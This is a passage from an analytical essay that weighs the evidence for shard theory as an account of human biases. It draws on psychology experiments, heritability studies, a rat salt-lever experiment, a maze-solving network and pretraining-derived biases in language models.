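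Shard theory does better with the poison label, which prospect theory does little to explain. Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff reported the experiment in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (1986). Participants watched sugar being poured into two bottles, then labeled one bottle as sugar and the other as sodium cyanide. They were less willing to drink sugar water made from the bottle with the cyanide label, although they knew what was in it. In a later study, Rozin and colleagues found reluctance even when the label read "not sodium cyanide". That label should not have made people reluctant if they were responding only to what they knew about the contents. The result suggests that the word itself has an effect, as Pope and Turner's explanation requires. Here shard theory also predicts the direction of the effect, because a shard that formed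 around warnings about poison should bid against drinking.

### Scope insensitivity

William Desvousges and colleagues carried out the standard study of scope insensitivity, published in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993). They asked people how much they would pay to cover oil ponds with nets to keep migrating birds from drowning. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

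One criticism is that the survey's wording made the numbers look alike. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994) that the survey also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cares about the survival of the population could reasonably treat all three losses as minor. Hanemann also cited other surveys in which people offered more money for larger benefits, so complete indifference to numbers is not the general rule.

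Even so, the bird study poses a problem for Pope and Turner's explanation, which relies on people having learned to help others one at a time and face to face, since very few people have ever rescued a duck. Concern for birds might spread from concern for people or pets, but that is an extra assumption. Kahneman and colleagues later proposed that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and offer an amount that matches how strongly they feel about the picture. This explains why the amounts barely changed with the number of birds, without assuming that people had helped birds before.

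In *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich found evidence that feelings matter in this way. They asked people to donate to save either one panda or four. People offered more for four when each panda was represented by a dot, but about the same for four as for one when each was represented by a cute picture. After prompting people to rely on feelings rather than calculation, they found the same insensitivity in offers for sets of five or ten music CDs. Learning to value things by seeing them smile can't explain the CD result.

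The panda result fits one part of the shard explanation and conflicts with another. One picture might activate a caring shard almost fully, so three more would add little. But Pope and Turner say people neglect large numbers because abstract information activates shards weakly, and in this experiment people paid more attention to the number when the pandas were represented abstractly.

Their explanation also implies that people should give more help to one identified child than to many described by a statistic. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found this in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). People who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while people who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with about a thousand people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the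 Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), they found no support for the difference. A photograph and a short story may be too unlike meeting a child to activate the shard much, in which case the original result was never good evidence for the theory.

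## Whether the explanations count as evidence for the theory

Pope and Turner's explanations of the five biases are retrodictions, meaning that they use the theory to derive facts that were already known when it was made. A retrodiction can be good evidence. General relativity accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, and this counted heavily in its favour because Newton's theory could not explain it. Likewise, a known bias supports shard theory only to the extent that rival theories make that bias less likely than shard theory does.

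Bayes' rule shows how much support to expect. If $T$ is shard theory, $R$ is a rival and $E$ is the bias, then

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid R)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shard theory makes a bias 90% likely and the rival makes it 85% likely. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so five such biases, if independent, would multiply the odds in favor of shard theory by only about 1.33. Someone who began by giving shard theory a 20% chance and the rival 80% would end by giving shard theory 25%. A single experiment whose result was 90% likely if shard theory is true and 10% likely if the rival is true would multiply the odds by nine, which would take 39 of the biases to match.

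Even 1.33 is probably too high. The five explanations all rely on the claim that context changes what people want, so a rival theory that includes this claim predicts the whole set about as well. Pope and Turner also chose which biases to explain from a very large literature, although to their credit they reported a pigeon result that seems to count against their account.

Framing might even lower the total. If shard theory doesn't predict which way people's answers will shift, it gives the observed direction a probability of about one half, while a rival that includes prospect theory might give it 90%, for a ratio of 0.56. Multiplying that by 1.06 for each of the other four biases gives a total of about 0.70, so the evidence would favor the rival even though shard theory explains all five biases.

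### What the theory rules out

Pope and Turner know that a theory like this could explain anything. They address this worry with an invented claim that people reliably become timid among tall sunflowers, which makes them easier to sell things to. They ask which past rewards could have built a shard with this effect. Someone may have enjoyed looking at sunflowers, which would strengthen a habit of going to see them, but nothing in that history would strengthen timidity. They conclude that no such shard exists and that the claim is false.

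Turner made a similar point in a discussion of Udell's overview. People obey cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, but seeing a bright blue painting or a dog does not make them obey such orders. He said shard theory would have trouble if normal people became especially deferential around chihuahuas.

These examples count against the idea that people have odd values for no reason, which Turner was arguing against. But no psychologist expects people to defer to chihuahuas either, so the examples don't favor shard theory over other theories. Pope and Turner also knew the sunflower claim was false, because they had made it up. A harder test would be to give shard theorists a list of obscure published effects mixed with invented ones, and see whether they could sort them better than people who had never heard of shard theory.

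The man in the lab coat comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram's participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks of up to 450 volts. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the maximum. Only about a fifth did so when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 30% when the participant had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate. When two other apparent participants refused to go on, 10% continued to the maximum.

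Pope and Turner suggest that rewards in the presence of parents and teachers strengthened most people's shards for obedience and cooperation. An authority figure recreates more of that context in the room than over the telephone. They say that they couldn't have predicted the 65% obedience rate. The direction of the changes fits their account well, but it also fits almost any account of social pressure. Milgram varied participants' distance from the experimenter and the victim because he already suspected that distance mattered.

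One reader of the essay proposed a way that shards could explain timidity around sunflowers. Sunflowers resemble other pleasant things, such as calm countryside and places unlike school or work. Rewards in such places could build a shard that links nature with timidity, and sunflowers are a strong symbol of nature. This explanation is weak because calm and timidity are different, but the theory has no rule for which similarities between situations count, so rejecting the explanation takes common sense. The same reader asked for some of the essay's explanations to be compared with explanations that don't use shards, which is the comparison that the odds require.

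Another reader asked whether the theory made any predictions that an experiment could falsify. The authors replied that the best way to falsify it is through its assumptions. If the brain did not do reinforcement learning, the reasoning would fail. If evolution had built the mind largely out of specialised modules, shards would not account for most of it. Experiments on the theory as a whole are difficult because a person's shards depend sensitively on that person's history, and the theory does not rule out "wide swaths of values or actions". The authors added that it shouldn't, since people do have a wide range of values.

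That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes the biases weaker evidence. If almost any set of values could arise from a suitable history, observing one set barely tests the theory. Checking its assumptions doesn't help much either, because rival theories share them. Proof that the brain learns from reward would support every other reward-based account of learning equally, although proof that it doesn't would refute shard theory. A proper test would have to measure or control the history, as the pigeon experiments did. Experimenters could do this to some extent with people by training new habits in the laboratory.

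### What belongs to shard theory alone

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022. He could find no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a full description of the agent. As far as he could tell, the theory does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. He thought even a toy formalism would help.

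Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) appeared a month later. Lang wrote it without reading Chan's summary, to keep it independent. He treats shard theory as a set of related claims to accept or reject one by one, several of which do not mention shards. He thinks the theory makes interesting, falsifiable predictions about people, but he found it hard to derive any about artificial agents trained by reinforcement. This is because nobody knows for certain that people learn by reinforcement, while the designers of an artificial agent already know that training strengthens whatever came before a reward, so naming the results adds little. Lang also notes that Turner has said that calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake.

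Lang's approach is useful here because the biases support some of the theory's claims more than others. Framing effects and projection bias are fairly direct evidence that context affects choice. They are much weaker evidence that past reward determines which contexts matter, and almost no evidence about whether shards bid for plans.

A participant in LessWrong's 2022 Review, in which users reassess posts from that year, was harsher. The reviewer thought that most of the theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that almost all of the true ones had already been made by others, mainly in work that treats the brain as a prediction machine or the mind as a group of agents. The reviewer considered the new claims somewhat confused, including the one about what genes can reach, and complained that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

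Unoriginal claims can be true, and agreement with earlier work can make a theory more credible. A reader of the essay noticed that bidding resembles the account of the lamprey in Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*. In this primitive fish, separate brain regions specialise in actions such as fleeing or tracking prey. Each region sends a bid to the striatum, which holds all actions in check and releases the one with the strongest bid. The reader took this as independent support, and it does make bidding a more plausible mechanism. But if bidding explains a bias, the older theory deserves as much credit as shard theory.

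The closest overlap is with behavioural economics. Another reader suggested that Pope and Turner had derived the theory of *constructed preferences* from first principles. In this theory, people form their preferences when they have to choose, rather than having them ready beforehand. The reader quoted the economist Douglas Bernheim, who holds that people combine the many aspects of an experience only when a choice or a question requires it, and that the weight of each aspect may depend on context.

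In reply, a defender of shard theory accepted the resemblance to Bernheim's account. Both accounts reject a hidden "true" utility function and give context a large role, but they have different aims. Bernheim wants to find the situations in which people choose with good information, and to infer from those choices what is good for them. Shard theory is meant to predict which circuits form in a brain that starts with certain rewards and nearly random wiring. The defender therefore sees it as a hypothesis about where context-dependent preferences come from.

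This seems right, and it limits what could count as evidence. An economist who believes in constructed preferences already expects framing effects, and expects hungry shoppers to choose differently from full ones. Shard theory adds the history of reward, which Pope and Turner mostly assume in their explanations.

### Genes, heritability and salt

Shard theory's case against inborn biases rests on what Turner calls information inaccessibility, not on the biases themselves. A person learns the concept of a sunk cost, and the brain stores it in a pattern of connections that differs from person to person. The genome was fixed before this learning happened, so it can't contain instructions for wiring a circuit to that pattern. Programmers have the same difficulty finding the concept of a tree in a network they have not yet trained.

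Turner uses the example of people blind from birth to answer the objection that a concept might form in roughly the same place in everyone, so that a gene could specify the place. Their brains are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he lowered his estimate of the chance that genes directly access several interesting kinds of thought from 8% to about 3%.

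Some readers thought this far too low. One suggested that the genome could store something like a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, find the cell that responds to them most strongly. Another argued that evolution had tied the newer parts of the brain to the older ones through signals from the body. The cortex learns partly by predicting those signals, so the thought of a dangerous man with a weapon comes to trigger old fear circuits without any gene having to locate that thought. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Even if it does, how it would work is much easier to see for danger than for the price of a theatre ticket.

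If Turner is right, the biases are unlikely to have evolved separately, but theories in which people learn them some other way are unaffected.

The most detailed objection is Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022). Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, considers shard theory a relatively "blank slate" view. He argues that genes build hearts and retinas without having to scan a finished one, so inaccessibility can't be a general obstacle to complex inborn traits. He also cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, so genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. Political values are about 40% heritable, and delay discounting, which is closely related to time inconsistency, is heritable too.

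Turner had already answered a similar objection with the example of mathematical ability. It is heritable, but our ancestors were under no pressure to do algebra, and genes are unlikely to contain a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how those regions are wired at the start. He expects something similar for biases. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. He also pointed out that reward circuits can vary, since breeders could hardly have produced tame foxes otherwise.

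Miller also thought shard theory implies that the influence of genes should fade after birth, whereas the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on Miller's essay that we should expect this rise if people differ in what they find rewarding. For example, a girl whose inborn rewards incline her towards authoritarian politics won't become an authoritarian until she hears the arguments for it, but by adulthood she has heard them and found them appealing.

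These replies show that heritability does not refute shard theory. But the theory can accommodate almost any level of heritability, so the level researchers find is not evidence for it. Miller's other finding, that a shared family upbringing usually has very little effect on how people turn out, is harder for the theory to explain. If scoldings at the dinner table created a shard against waste, children raised together should be more alike in their response to sunk costs than their genes alone would make them. Researchers could test this with a twin study.

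A rat experiment that Steven Byrnes drew attention to poses a clearer problem for the theory. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, who published the experiment in 2014, raised rats that had never lacked salt and put them in a cage where, whenever a lever appeared, they were immediately sprayed with extremely salty water. The rats came to fear the lever. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats were drawn to the lever, although every past experience with it had been unpleasant.

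No past reward could have built a shard in favour of that lever. A reader raised this case in a comment on the essay, along with mammals that avoid the young of their species until they give birth and then immediately care for their own. A defender of the theory conceded that hardcoded mechanisms predict both results better, and that a pure version of shard theory "loses points". These results therefore multiply the theory's odds by a ratio well below one. The lever case also complicates the explanation of projection bias. If a bodily need can make something attractive that was never rewarding before, then hunger may increase cravings directly, rather than because past rewards came when the person was hungry.

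*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer ErisApprentice, compares the theory with broader research on learning. Shard theory's emphasis on context has a good precedent in conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a signal with what follows it. But the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make value learning less local than it supposes. For example, an adult who reads that a favourite food contains lead may immediately stop wanting it, without having had a bad experience eating it.

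### Evidence from artificial networks

Researchers can look inside artificial networks, which gives these networks one advantage over people as a test of the theory. In late 2022, Turner informally predicted what an agent would learn from training on mazes whose exit was always red and somewhere on the right. He expected separate tendencies to go right and to go to red things, each taking effect in its own context, rather than a single goal of reaching the exit.

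Turner and colleagues then examined a similar network in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze, and the researchers could change its route by altering a few internal signals. Turner saw this as evidence that real systems develop several situational shards. Other researchers had already shown that the network was drawn to the corner, but Turner had described the general pattern beforehand. The result is therefore better evidence for his claim than any of the biases, though it isn't evidence about why people honour sunk costs.

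Turner did not develop the theory much further, though he did not say that the evidence had gone against it. He later explained that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some people told him that everyone already knew these things, though they didn't seem to him to understand them, and he felt he was failing to convey his intuitions. More theory also seemed less important to him while its basic claims were unconfirmed, so he turned to experiments.

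The most recent exchange, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), concerns language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One participant thought that shard theory describes current models fairly well, and animals better than adult humans. Smarter systems might reflect on their conflicting aims and settle on a more consistent set, which the theory would no longer describe. This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but it also raises a difficulty for the theory's explanation of biases. If the theory works best for unreflective creatures, it should explain lapses such as the hungry shopper's better than it explains a considered refusal to waste a ticket.

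Language models show some of the same biases as people. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of how to follow instructions. Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky tested more than 30 biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) to find out which stage they come from. They swapped the fine-tuning data between models and found that a model's pattern of biases depended mainly on pretraining.

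So a network can acquire human-like biases from prediction, with little or no reward. But these models learn to predict text written by people who already had the biases, and a model can pick up the sunk cost effect from their stories and arguments regardless of how those people acquired it. The result is therefore not necessarily a problem for a theory that traces biases to reinforcement.
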